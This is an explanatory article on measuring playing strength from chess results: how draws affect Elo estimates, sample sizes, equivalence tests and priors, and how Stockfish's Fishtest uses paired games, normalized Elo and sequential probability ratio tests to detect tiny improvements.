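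The ICCF's compromise would have made this drift a serious problem. Its parameters predict 80% draws between players rated 2500, but the real rate is about 95%. If draws had counted as evidence of strength, top ratings would have kept rising until the predicted rate matched the real one, at a rating of about 4090.

The ICCF's algorithm avoids this by counting a draw as exactly half a win when it updates the ratings. It still uses the strength-dependent formulas to calculate the expected score, so the stronger player's expected score is lower in a game between two strong players. But two equal players who draw keep almost exactly the same ratings. In ICCF's worked example, a player rated 1900 beats one opponent, draws with a player rated 2000, loses to a third and finishes the period at 1904. The draw adds about 1.5 points because it was slightly better than expected.

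The override matters most for players with different styles. Suppose Dora and Emil each play 100 games against opponents whose ratings are known to be 2500. Dora wins 10, draws 80 and loses 10. Emil wins 2, draws 96 and loses 2. Both score 50%, so a system that counts draws as half-wins rates both at 2500. With the best-fitting parameters and no override, maximum likelihood would put Dora at about 2240 and Emil at about 2530.

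Emil might be the stronger player, since weaker players make more mistakes and so have more decisive games. But Dora might be just as strong and take more risks. She won as many games as she lost, as we would expect if she were as strong as her opponents. The 290-point gap comes entirely from the assumption that players who draw less are weaker.

### Why draws cannot settle the level of play

We can use game results to test part of that assumption. Players rated 2000 beat players rated 1500 often enough to establish who is stronger, so we can check whether stronger players draw more among themselves than weaker players do. In Glickman's data, they do. This is much harder to check at the top, where there are few decisive games to establish who is stronger.

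We can't test another part of the assumption with the games alone. Suppose the draw rate between equal players in some group rises from 80% to 95% over ten years. Everyone may have become stronger while β₀ stayed the same. In that case, each player would have gained about 475 points with the best-fitting β₁, or about 1,590 with the ICCF's. Alternatively, β₀ may have risen while nobody became stronger, perhaps because players now choose safer openings.

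The two explanations predict the same results for every game within the group. If every player's strength increases by some amount *c*, subtracting β₁ × c from β₀ cancels the effect on draws, and a similar change to α₀ cancels the effect on White's advantage. More games between the same players would therefore not distinguish the explanations, but evidence from outside the group, such as games against an unchanged old engine, might.

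Lockwood's proposal included a plan to retune β₀ if the draw rate changed. This treats a rise in draws as a change in the game rather than an improvement in the players. That is a sensible choice for an organisation that wants its titles to keep their value, but the results are also consistent with the players having improved.

Even if the assumption were correct, it would not help much with measuring the gap between two players. In a match between them, the model estimates the difference in their strengths from wins and losses, and draws mainly indicate their average strength. All the finished games of the 34th correspondence championship final were draws. If Glickman's model were fitted to those games alone, with a positive β₁ and no override, maximum likelihood would push all the players' ratings up without limit and leave the gaps between them undetermined.

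## How many contests are needed, and how large a gap can ties hide?

A match score depends partly on luck, so a measured gap means little unless it is larger than the gaps luck often produces between equal players. Frequent draws make the score less noisy, but they leave few decisive games for estimating the ratio of wins to losses. A long run of draws can therefore show that two players would score almost equally against each other without showing whether one would win nearly every decisive game.

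### The noise in a score

Suppose two equal players draw a share *d* of their games and split the rest evenly. A draw gives each of them half a point, which is exactly the average result. A decisive game gives 1 or 0, which is half a point away from the average. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so for one game it is

(1 − d) × (½)² = (1 − d)/4.

Averaging over N independent games divides the variance by N. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score:

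standard error of the score = ½ × √((1 − d)/N).

Near a score of one half, each percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points, or more exactly 6.95. In Elo points, then,

standard error of the Elo gap = 347 × √((1 − d)/N).

About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. In *Estimating ELO difference*, Farina asked other chess programmers how large the error in a match result was likely to be. H. G. Muller suggested approximating this 95% margin as 560/√N Elo points for N games, assuming that a third of them would be draws. Another poster objected that engines often draw two thirds of their games, which would reduce the 560 to about 400. Kai Laskos gave a formula that includes the draw rate, and for equal players it equals twice the standard error above.

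The post *Do You need more than 1000 games really?* reports a 1,000-game match between two versions of Stockfish in which one side won 134 games, drew 788 and lost 78. The measured Elo gap is 19 points with a standard error of 5, so the true gap is probably between about 10 and 29 points. With the same number of games and no draws, the standard error would have been 11 points.

More draws make the estimate more precise, because a draw between near-equals is close to the expected score, whereas a win or a loss is about half a point away from it. For example, a match with 19 wins, 79 draws and 2 losses gives an Elo gap of 60 points, and so does a match with 117 wins, 83 losses and no draws. The standard error is about 15 points for the first match and about 25 for the second, although the second has twice as many games.

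When fewer games are drawn, luck can make equal engines look further apart. rebel13.nl's *Experiments* describes a simulation in which identical engines each won, drew and lost a third of their games. One match of 5,000 games ended with a score of 51.1%, which suggests a gap of about 7 Elo points. The standard error for such a match is 4 points, so about 6% of matches between identical engines will show a gap at least that large. If the engines had drawn 95% of their games, the standard error would have been 1.1 points, and luck would almost never have produced a gap of 7.

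To plan a match, experimenters usually accept a 5% chance of finding a gap between equals and ask for an 80% chance of finding a real gap of a chosen size. The second figure is called the *power*. Meeting both targets requires the real gap to be about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 come from the error rate and 0.84 from the power. If the stronger player's expected score is one half plus an edge *e*, the number of games needed is

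N = 7.85 × (1 − d) / (4e²),

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. An edge of one percentage point, or 7 Elo points, takes about 19,600 games to detect if there are no draws, 9,800 if half the games are draws and 980 if 95% are.

For the same edge, a match with more draws is shorter because its decisive games are much more one-sided, so the two cases involve different kinds of players. Without draws, an edge of one percentage point means 51 wins for every 49 losses. With 95% draws, only five games in a hundred are decisive, and a stronger player with the same edge averages 3.5 wins and 1.5 losses in those five.

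### Holding the win-to-loss ratio fixed

The conclusion reverses if the win-to-loss ratio stays the same while draws become more common. A player with a ratio of *r* wins a share p = r/(r + 1) of the decisive games. With draws left out, the edge is p − ½, and the number of decisive games needed is

n = 7.85 / (4 × (p − ½)²).

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the same rule to plan studies in which people choose between the outputs of two AI models, but with 90% power, which raises the 7.85 to about 10.5.

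For a ratio of 2, *p* is two thirds and *n* is about 71 decisive games, whatever the draw rate. Producing that many takes 71/(1 − *d*) games in total, or about 140 at a draw rate of 50%, 1,400 at 95% and 7,100 at 99%.

| Win-to-loss ratio | Decisive games needed | Total at 50% draws | Total at 95% draws | Total at 99% draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 950 | 1,900 | 19,000 | 95,000 |
| 1.5 | 196 | 390 | 3,900 | 19,600 |
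| 2 | 71 | 140 | 1,400 | 7,100 |
| 4 | 22 | 44 | 440 | 2,200 |

The formula is an approximation and is least reliable in the bottom row, where it relies on only 22 decisive games. Similar arithmetic works for two AI systems that take the same test, if questions that only one system gets right are counted as the decisive games. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that sample sizes planned this way achieved 80% to 83% power on real results.

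Engine programmers can run 1,400 games against one opponent, which no correspondence player could do. According to rebel13.nl, in about 2011 they began testing changes with 10,000 to 20,000 very fast games.

Real engines fall between the two cases. Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* includes an experiment by Andreas Strangmüller in which the engine Komodo played 3,000-game matches against a copy of itself that had half as much time. When the copy had about ten seconds per game, the side with more time won 45% of games, drew 49% and lost 6%. When the copy had about 21 minutes, the figures were 19%, 77% and 4%. The Elo gap fell from 144 points to 51, and the win-to-loss ratio fell from 7.7 to 4.3. By the formula above, the number of games needed to tell which side had more time rose from about 26 to about 86. More games were needed here when draws were more common, partly because fewer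 games were decisive and partly because the decisive games were less one-sided.

### A match of 120 draws

Suppose two players draw all 120 games of a match. The standard-error formula is useless here, because setting *d* to 1 gives an error of zero, as though 120 games had measured the gap perfectly.

A better approach is to find the highest rate of decisive games that would still leave the players a reasonable chance of drawing 120 in a row. If a share *q* of their games is decisive in the long run, the chance of 120 straight draws is (1 − q)¹²⁰. This equals 5% when *q* is 2.5% and is smaller for any higher *q*, so we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2.5% of their games are decisive. In medicine this calculation is called the rule of three, because the limit after N games, all drawn, is close to 3/N.

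The gap is largest if one side wins all the decisive games. Its expected score is then about 0.512, which corresponds to an Elo gap of about 9 points, so 120 draws rule out a larger gap in either direction. For a long match of N straight draws, the limit is roughly 1,040/N points, so 1,200 draws would bring it below one point. Short matches rule out much less, and Carlsen and Caruana's twelve draws in 2018 are compatible with a gap of up to 78 points.

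A run of draws sets no upper limit on the win-to-loss ratio. Suppose two pairs of players each produce a decisive game 1% of the time. In one pair the players share the decisive games equally, and in the other the same player wins 999 out of every 1,000. Both pairs have a 30% chance of drawing 120 games in a row, so such a run is no evidence for either ratio. A longer run would lower the limit on the Elo gap further but provide no information about the ratio.

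After 120 draws, we have a very good estimate of the expected score, but we have learned almost nothing about which player would do better from harder positions, where more games are decisive.

### Three wins and no losses

Now suppose that one player wins 3 of the 120 games and draws the other 117. The score is 0.5125, an Elo gap of about 9 points. Chess programmers often convert such a record into a "likelihood of superiority", for which Chessprogramming wiki gives a formula that uses only wins and losses: the probability that a standard normal variable is below

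(wins − losses) / √(wins + losses).

The formula gives 96% for three wins and no losses, but three games are weak evidence. If two players are equal, a player chosen in advance has a one in eight chance of winning the first three decisive games, and the chance that either player does so is one in four. The formula treats the number of wins as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for three games.

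An exact interval uses the true probabilities instead of the approximation. Let *p* again be the share of decisive games that the match winner would win in the long run. The chance of winning three out of three is p³, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is 0.29, so a 95% interval excludes all values below 0.29. It excludes no high values, because a player who always wins the decisive games would also have won 3–0. The interval for the win-to-loss ratio runs from 0.41 to infinity. The player who won 3–0 might therefore be the weaker one and lose more than two decisive games for each win.

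The table applies the same method to several records.

| Wins–losses | Observed ratio | Exact 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | undefined | 0 to infinity |
| 3–0 | infinite | 0.41 to infinity |
| 8–0 | infinite | 1.7 to infinity |
| 19–2 | 9.5 | 2.3 to 84 |
| 134–78 | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.3 |

An unbeaten player needs at least six wins before the 95% interval excludes equal strength. Even 19 wins and 2 losses leave the ratio of wins to losses very uncertain. In the example from Stockfish's developers, which has those results plus 79 draws, the 95% interval for the Elo gap runs from about 30 to 90 points. On Davidson's scale, it runs from about 140 to 770.

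Exact limits can also be calculated for the 3–0 match. With 95% confidence, the winner's long-run share of wins is below 6.3%, so its Elo advantage is at most 22 points. The other player's share of wins is below 2.5%, so any advantage it has is at most 9 points. In the match of 120 draws, both limits were 9 points. The three decisive games allow for a larger gap because they show that these players do not always draw.

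Posters in *Throwing out draws to calculate Elo* (2020) argued about a more extreme record: eight wins, no losses and a practically unlimited number of draws. Dann Corbit found it absurd to call the winner almost certainly superior after so many draws. Others replied, correctly, that Corbit was confusing the likelihood of superiority with its size. If the players were equal, a given side would win all eight decisive games only once in 256 attempts, no matter how many draws came in between. But with 10,000 draws, the Elo gap would be only about 0.3 points, so the winner, though very probably better, would hardly ever win a game.

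### Showing that a gap is small

A match may fail to reveal a gap because the gap is tiny or because the match was too short. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) distinguish "no evidence of a difference" from "evidence of no meaningful difference" and complain that researchers still routinely report the first as if it were the second.

A
 difference that is not statistically significant may still be large, as an experiment on chess openings shows. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had a weakened version of Stockfish play itself after various forced first moves. White won 40.0% of 870 games that began with 1.d3, a one-square pawn move, and 46.9% of games that began with one of nine other moves. The difference was much too large to be explained by chance. When Flick and colleagues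 played new games to check it, White won 37.4% after 1.d3 and 40.0% after the other moves, which was not a statistically significant difference. But only 270 of the new games began with 1.d3, and their results were compatible both with no deficit and with one as large as before. Flick and colleagues therefore did not conclude that 1.d3 was as good as the other moves.

The usual way to show that a gap is small is an *equivalence test*. The experimenter first chooses a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The experimenter then tests two hypotheses separately: that the first player is better by at least the margin, and that the second player is. An experimenter who can reject both at the 5% level can conclude that the gap is smaller than the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval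 lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end has its own 5% error rate.

Suppose two players agree before a match that an Elo gap of less than 10 points would not matter. If they draw all 120 games, the interval for the gap runs from −9 to 9, which shows equivalence. If one player wins three games and the other 117 are draws, the interval runs from −9 to 22, which does not show equivalence. A match of only 12 games, all drawn, would not be enough either, because the interval would run from −78 to 78.

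A gap can also be both real and too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) lists four outcomes of combining an ordinary test with an equivalence test: a difference, equivalence, both or neither. In the 1,000-game Stockfish match, the 90% interval for the Elo gap is about 11 to 28 points. The match shows both a difference and equivalence if the equivalence margin is 30 points, but only a difference if the margin is 10.

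The result can therefore depend on the margin, and an experimenter who chooses the margin after seeing the data can often get the result they want. The margin has to be chosen beforehand and justified. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 percentage points for comparing eight AI models near the ceiling of a test, because the gap between them and another group of models was 30 to 48 points. That margin is sensible for deciding whether the eight belong together, but models within 5 points of each other could still differ by enough to matter to someone choosing among them.

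*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin at which the data would pass the test, without having to choose one beforehand. For the match of 120 draws, that margin is about 9 Elo points, which readers can compare with whatever difference matters to them.

Equivalence tests need slightly more data than ordinary ones, as Lakens notes. To have an 80% chance of showing that the gap between two equal players is within a given margin, the margin must be about 2.93 standard errors. Detecting a gap with the same probability requires the gap to be 2.8 standard errors. For a margin of 10 Elo points, the equivalence test needs about 10,300 games without draws, 5,200 at a 50% draw rate and 520 at 95%. Frequent draws make it easier to show that the Elo gap is small, but harder to show that the win-to-loss ratio is close to 1. Ruling out a ratio of 2 or more in either direction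 takes about 77 decisive games, or 1,540 games in total at a 95% draw rate.

Developers of AI models often claim equivalence informally. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, which needs less memory than the original, performed about as well. None of them stated a margin in advance. Singh also calculated how many test questions such claims require, but the formula uses 0.84 for the power where Lakens uses 1.28. Lakens's value is correct because an estimate can miss the margin on either side. Singh's formula gives a power of about 60% rather than the intended 80%, and all the question counts should be about 39% higher. For example, it would take about 3,000 questions, rather than 2,164, to show that a typical compressed model is within 2 points of the original on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

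Studies with human judges have the same problem. In Lee's example, one of two chatbots wins 56% of the judgments that are not ties. Detecting that preference with 90% power would take about 731 such judgments. If a study of 500 finds no significant difference, the most likely explanation is that it was too small.

### What a prior adds

A Bayesian analysis can put an upper limit on the win-to-loss ratio even after 120 draws. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing the analyst's beliefs before the match, and updates it with the results. If the results contain no information about the ratio, the update leaves the prior unchanged, so the limit comes entirely from the prior.

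The table gives the 95th percentile of the ratio under each of three priors. The first treats every share of decisive games as equally likely. The second starts from Glickman's assumption that the strengths of unrated correspondence players have a standard deviation of 250 points, so the difference between two such players has a standard deviation of about 354 points. The third gives the difference a standard deviation of 100 points, which might suit two players whose other results suggest that they are close in strength.

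| Prior | Upper limit after 120 draws | Upper limit after 3 wins and 117 draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit |
| Every share equally likely | 19 | 78 |
| Two unrated correspondence players | 28 | about 90 |
| Two players believed to be close | 2.6 | about 3.5 |

After 120 draws, the limit ranges from 2.6 to 28, depending only on the choice of prior. Even three wins barely change the answer for an analyst who already believed the players were close.

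Leaving out a prior does not necessarily make an estimate more neutral. Newman points out that maximum likelihood in effect assumes that all rating differences are equally probable, however large. Because there are infinitely many large differences, almost all the weight falls on enormous gaps, so one-sided results produce infinite estimates. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) states that the estimates for a group of players are finite only if a chain of victories leads from every player to every other. Top-level correspondence events now rarely meet this condition, but an estimate with a suitable prior always exists.

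A prior is most useful when it summarises real evidence, such as each player's results against other opponents. But those results may not predict how the two players will do against each other. In one experiment by Flick and colleagues, Stockfish's middle strength setting won all 200 games against the lowest. Taken alone, that result implies an Elo gap of at least 730 points, with no upper limit. The highest setting beat the middle one by about 470 points. A prior that assumed these gaps add up would have put most of its weight on a gap of well over 1,000 points between the highest and lowest settings, but the actual gap was 474.

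Anyone who reports a limit based on a prior should therefore also report the limit without it. If the limit is 28 with the prior and infinite without it, readers can see that the 28 came from the prior.

### When the formulas fail

All these calculations assume that the games are independent and that the number of games did not depend on the results. Computer matches can easily violate both assumptions.

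Chess engines often repeat the same moves when they start from the same position under the same conditions. If a match of 120 draws consists of 12 different games played ten times each, it contains only 12 observations, and the limit on the Elo gap is 78 points instead of 9. Flick and colleagues checked for repeated games in a follow-up experiment by saving the moves of every game. No two of the 1,800 games shared their first 20 moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately.

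Games can also depend on each other without being identical. Ten games from the same opening may all be draws because the opening tends to produce draws, so they provide less evidence than ten games from different openings. If any two games from the same opening have a correlation of 0.1, ten games from each of twelve openings carry about as much information about the average score as 63 independent games. Test questions on the same subject have a similar effect in comparisons of AI models, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) includes a correction for such groups. Dependence can also reduce noise. Engine testers usually play each opening twice with sides exchanged, and the simple formula then overstates the noise unless they count each pair of games as one result.

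Stopping when one side is ahead makes testers more likely to declare a winner between equal systems. If they check a match between equals at ten evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the result looks significant at the 5% level, they will declare a winner about 19% of the time. With enough checks, they will almost always declare one.

The thread *I will continue the match until there is a diffence of 7*, which contains Theron (2000), is named after a plan to play until one program led by seven games. Two equal programs would also finish such a match, after 49 decisive games on average, and one of them would always appear to be better. But if one program wins twice as many games as it loses, it will be the first to lead by seven in 128 matches out of 129. It would be a mistake to analyse the final score as if the match length had been fixed beforehand. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*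 describes a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks by design.

Choosing the most striking of many results has much the same effect as stopping when ahead. In the 2020 argument about draws, Corbit simulated 100,000 matches between equal engines and sorted them by result. The most lopsided match had a likelihood of superiority of 99.996%. Another poster replied that statistics cannot protect someone who deliberately picks out extremely unlikely cases. Flick and colleagues had also picked 1.d3 because it was the worst of ten moves. They corrected for this, but expected the true deficit to be smaller than they first measured.

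Picking the best option from a list is harder than comparing two players. Flick and colleagues simulated ten openings whose true win rates differed by a standard deviation of three percentage points. After 290 games with each, the opening with the most wins was actually the best in only 44% of simulations. Raising that to 80% took about 5,000 games per opening. Even with 290 games, the best opening was among the top three in 78% of simulations, so a modest experiment can produce a useful shortlist even when it can't reliably identify the best one.

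## How do chess-engine developers detect very small differences?

Detecting an Elo gap of one or two points can take hundreds of thousands of games. Stockfish's developers routinely look for gaps this small, because most changes to such a strong engine make little difference. They play the games on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. Gary Linscott built Fishtest, and the Stockfish developer Marco Costalba announced it in 2013 in *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework*.

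A developer submits a modified version of Stockfish, called a patch. According to Fishtest's documentation, the volunteers' computers download the patch and the current version, play them against each other and upload the results. By the release of version 16, Stockfish's developers could run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores. Fishtest also checks for computers whose results differ from the rest by more than chance would explain.

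According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a patch normally has to pass two tests. The first gives each side ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, and the second gives six times as much. Making the engine run 1% faster gains about 2.1 Elo points in the short games and 1.4 in the long ones, according to Stockfish's *Useful data*. Gains this small are worth finding because they add up. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo points ahead of version 18.

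### Counting games in pairs

Fishtest plays each opening twice, with sides exchanged, and counts the two games as one result. A pair can earn an engine 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. Statisticians call a model with these five outcomes *pentanomial*, and one that counts each game separately as a win, draw or loss *trinomial*.

Stockfish's developers used pairs of games to measure the value of endgame tables, which list the correct result of every position with six or fewer pieces. Stockfish 17.1 played 25,000 pairs of short games against a copy of itself that could use the tables. The first column below gives the points the version without tables earned in a pair. The last column gives the number of pairs expected to have that score if the two games in each pair were independent.

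| Points in the pair | Actual pairs | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1,919 |
| ½ | 5,293 | 6,227 |
| 1 | 14,349 | 8,839 |
| 1½ | 5,085 | 6,145 |
| 2 | 143 | 1,869 |

The version without tables earned 24,909 points from 50,000 games, a score of 49.82%. Far more pairs of games ended level than if the games had been independent. The developers had chosen unbalanced openings, which give one side a clear advantage, so each engine often won the game in which it had the better side. This happened in about 8,300 of the 14,349 level pairs, and the rest consisted of two draws.

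If we count games singly, a win and a loss from the same opening both add to the noise. If we count them as a pair, they cancel out. To see how much this helps, take the engine's average score within each pair, which is 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. In 273 pairs, this average is ½ away from the middle value, and in 10,378 pairs it is ¼ away. The overall score is so close to one half that we can measure the variance from there:

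(273 × (½)² + 10,378 × (¼)²) / 25,000 = 0.0287.

About 45% of the games were draws. If the games were independent, the variance of one game's score would be (1 − 0.45)/4, or 0.138, and the variance of the average of two games would be half that, 0.0688. The actual variance of the two-game average is about 2.4 times smaller, so scoring games in pairs gives the same precision as scoring about 2.4 times as many games individually. The measured Elo gap is −1.26 points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.46. Treating the games as independent would have given a margin of 2.26.

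Pairs also reduce noise when the openings are close to balanced, though by much less. The mathematician Michel Van den Bergh, posting as Michel (2019) in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, found that pairing reduced the variance by about 15% with the openings Fishtest used then. He considered whether this was because some openings favoured one side or because two versions of Stockfish tended to play similar games from the same position. Kai Laskos found that the variance fell by the same 12% whether the two versions were consecutive or far apart, which is evidence against the second explanation.

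The first explanation could account for the whole effect only if the advantage in the openings varied with a standard deviation of roughly 81 Elo points. Laskos played 100 games from each of 100 openings and estimated a standard deviation of about 70. Michel then grouped the results of about 150 Fishtest tests by opening and got a similar figure. Differences between openings therefore probably explain most of the effect.

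### Normalized Elo

An Elo gap of −1.26 points does not tell us how many games it would take to detect it, because that also depends on the noise. *Normalized Elo* combines the two. If σ (sigma) is the noise per game, then

normalized Elo = 347.4 × (score − ½) / σ.

For game pairs, σ is the square root of twice the variance calculated above. In the endgame-table test, it is √(2 × 0.02867), or 0.2395. The version without tables scored 0.00182 below one half, which is −0.00182/0.2395 × 347.4, or −2.64 normalized Elo.

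The constant 347.4 makes normalized Elo equal ordinary Elo for nearly equal players who never draw. In that case σ is ½, and each percentage point of score is worth about 7 points on both scales. Draws and paired games reduce σ, which makes the normalized figure larger than the ordinary one.

The standard error of the score is σ/√N for N games. Dividing by σ removes it from the formula, so

standard error in normalized Elo = 347.4/√N.

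For 50,000 games, the standard error is 1.55 and the 95% margin is 3.05, so the test result is −2.64 ± 3.05. The range, −5.7 to 0.4, includes zero, so even 50,000 games did not establish that the tables help. Any benefit under these conditions is probably below 5.7 normalized Elo, or 2.7 ordinary points. Endgame tables used to matter more. In earlier tests by Stockfish's developers, they added about 16 Elo points to version 11, but only 7 to version 12, the first to evaluate positions with a neural network, and 3 to version 15.

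The number of games needed to detect a gap also depends only on its size in normalized Elo. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% error rate, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, as before. For a gap of *x* normalized Elo, this gives

N = 7.85 × 347.4² / x², or about 950,000 / x².

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 normalized Elo, developers need about 38,000 games, and for a gap of 1 they need about 950,000. If the tables' true value is 2.64 normalized Elo, they would need about 136,000 games, nearly three times as many as they played.

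The draw rate does not appear in this formula because σ already includes its effect. Suppose two pairs of players each have a gap of 5 normalized Elo, and we count their games individually. If the first pair never draws, the stronger player scores 50.72%. If the second pair draws 95% of its games, the stronger player scores only 50.16%, but the noise is smaller by the same factor. Both gaps take about 38,000 games to detect.

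However, if the win-to-loss ratio stays the same, more draws reduce the normalized Elo gap. A player who wins two games for every loss is 123 normalized Elo ahead in conditions where equal players never draw, 86 where they draw half their games, and 27 where they draw 95%. Testers can use normalized Elo to calculate how many games they need to detect a given lead, but they still have to find conditions in which the lead is large.

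The normalized gap also helps developers choose test conditions. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* says that the computing time a test needs is proportional to the length of a game divided by the square of the normalized gap. If games take twice as long, the normalized gap has to grow by more than 41% for the test to need less computing time. Michel considered a similar trade-off when he suggested limiting engines by the number of positions they search instead of by time. This might bring the score closer to one half, but it could still make testing more efficient if it reduced the noise by a larger proportion.

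### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Most patches are either clearly bad or have too little effect to matter, and playing 950,000 games with each would waste computer time. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, lets developers check the results after every game without the extra false positives that repeated checks usually cause.

The test compares two hypotheses about a patch. Suppose draws are impossible, and the patch wins 50% of its games under the first hypothesis and 60% under the second. The tester keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the second hypothesis divided by their probability under the first. The ratio starts at 1. Each win multiplies it by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each loss multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

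The tester also sets two thresholds for stopping the test, which are 19 and 1/19 for error rates of 5%. The patch passes if the ratio reaches 19 and fails if it falls to 1/19. Otherwise, the engines play another game. The patch would pass after seventeen straight wins or fail after fourteen straight losses. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the ratio would be about 7.5, so the test would continue.

The number 19 is 95% divided by 5%. Any sequence of results that ends at the upper line is about 19 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. Such sequences have a total probability of 95% if the second hypothesis is true, so their total must be about 5% if the first is true. This holds whenever the test ends, so checking the results repeatedly doesn't raise the error rate. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios, which puts the lines at −2.94 and 2.94.

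### Handling unknown draw rates

Real games can end in draws, and a hypothesis about the gap alone does not determine the draw rate. Testers used to fill in the missing probabilities with a version of Rao and Kupper's rating model. In *The SPRT without draw model, elo model or whatever*, Michel called this procedure "ridiculously circuitous" and proposed a generalized test that needs no such model.

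For each hypothesis, the generalized test finds the win, draw and loss probabilities that are consistent with the stated gap and make the actual results most probable. It then calculates the likelihood ratio from these two sets of probabilities. Fishtest does the same with the five probabilities for game pairs. Because the test estimates these probabilities from the data, its error rates are approximate, but Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* reports that simulations support many of the formulas.

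When the hypotheses are two nearby values in normalized Elo, x₀ and x₁, the logarithm of the ratio is close to

N × (x₁ − x₀) × (x − m) / 347.4²,

where *x* is the measured gap and *m* is the midpoint between the hypotheses. The total rises if the patch does better than the midpoint and falls if it does worse.

A patch that Pollock cites in *Ptnml(0-2)* passed the long test, with hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5, after 184,664 games. Its measured gain was 1.11 Elo points, or 2.46 normalized Elo. For this patch, the formula gives 184,664 × 2 × 0.96 / 347.4², or 2.94, which matches the upper line.

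The tester must stop as soon as the total reaches either line. In the thread where Michel proposed the generalized test, a programmer called Ferdy tried the code on a match with 637 wins, 1,271 draws and 559 losses. The code reported that the stronger program had failed the test. Ferdy had entered all the losses and draws before the wins, so the total fell below the lower line at the first win, and the code kept that result to the end. Michel calculated a total of 2.40 from the complete record, which was between the two lines, so the games did not yet justify either conclusion.

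### Which patches pass?

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists Fishtest's hypotheses as 0 and 2 for the short test and 0.5 and 2.5 for the long one. The table gives the approximate chances of passing, assuming a patch has the same normalized gain in both tests.

| True gain | Passes short test | Passes long test | Passes both | Average games in short test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
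| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% | 160,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% | 262,000 |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% | 160,000 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 88,000 |

Few worthless patches pass the tests, but most patches worth 1 normalized Elo also fail. A developer could keep submitting slight variations of a failed idea until one passed by luck, so Stockfish's guidelines generally limit each idea to four or five attempts.

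A fixed-length match with the same 5% error rates would need about 327,000 games to tell a gain of 0 from a gain of 2. The sequential test needs about half as many on average if either hypothesis is exactly right. *SPRTs* (Steinhilber, 2023) reports similar savings, of 50% and more, in other fields. An individual test can still run much longer than average, especially when the true gain is near the midpoint between the two hypotheses.

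A test's average length is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between its hypotheses, as Michel shows in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*. Developers of weaker engines, which are easier to improve, can therefore save a lot of time by using hypotheses further apart. The wiki suggests 0 and 10 for most of these engines, which would take 1/25 as many games as 0 and 2 on the same scale.

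Fishtest's settings are inefficient for detecting large differences. In the thread *sprt and margin of error*, to which Ajedrecista contributed, Linscott advised using different settings for changes worth 60 or 70 Elo. If the true gap is 60 normalized Elo, a test between hypotheses of 0 and 2 takes about 3,000 games, while a test between 0 and 60 takes fewer than 200.

Developers also test patches that simplify the code. These do not have to make the engine stronger, so the two hypotheses are that the patch changes its strength by −1.75 or by 0.25 normalized Elo. A simplification that doesn't affect strength has about a 90% chance of passing each test, and one that weakens the engine by 1.75 has a 5% chance. Passing is evidence that the engine has not become much weaker, but it doesn't show that the two versions are equally strong.

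### Why a passing patch looks better than it is

A sequential test is good at deciding whether to accept a patch, but it tends to exaggerate the size of the gain, because a patch with a lucky start may reach the upper line before its luck has averaged out. The measured gain at that point depends almost entirely on the stopping line and the number of games played. With hypotheses of 0 and 2 normalized Elo, a patch that passes after 20,000 games has a measured gain of about 9.9, compared with about 2.8 for one that passes after 100,000 games.

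For a patch with a true gain of 2, the measured gain averages about 2.6 over all tests and 2.7 over those it passes. A worthless patch that passes by luck also averages about 2.7, because a result on the upper line is 19 times as probable under a gain of 2 as under a gain of 0, however many games the test took. The length of a passed test therefore does not help to distinguish a worthless patch from one worth 2.

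Fishtest corrects for early stopping by treating the running total as a random walk between the two lines. For any assumed gain, this model gives the probability of each possible ending, from the fastest failure (the worst) to the fastest pass (the best). The corrected estimate is the gain at which the test would have been equally likely to end better or worse than it did.

According to Stockfish's FAQ, the corrected estimates are unbiased only if failed patches are included. Developers keep only the patches that pass, and these tend to have been lucky in testing, so their estimates are too high on average. To measure overall progress, the developers play a separate match against an older release, and the gain is typically smaller than the sum of the estimates for the individual patches. Part of the difference may arise because patches that happen to suit Fishtest's usual openings are more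 likely to pass.

### Near relatives, fixed conditions

Each Fishtest result compares two versions of the same engine, which share nearly all their code, at a particular speed and from a particular set of openings. An improvement against an earlier version may be smaller against a different engine. Its size may also change with the time available, so Fishtest repeats the short test with longer games, though these still last only a few minutes. For patches that should do better with more time, Stockfish's guidelines allow games with three minutes per side, or one minute per side on eight processor threads. Both are far faster than correspondence chess.

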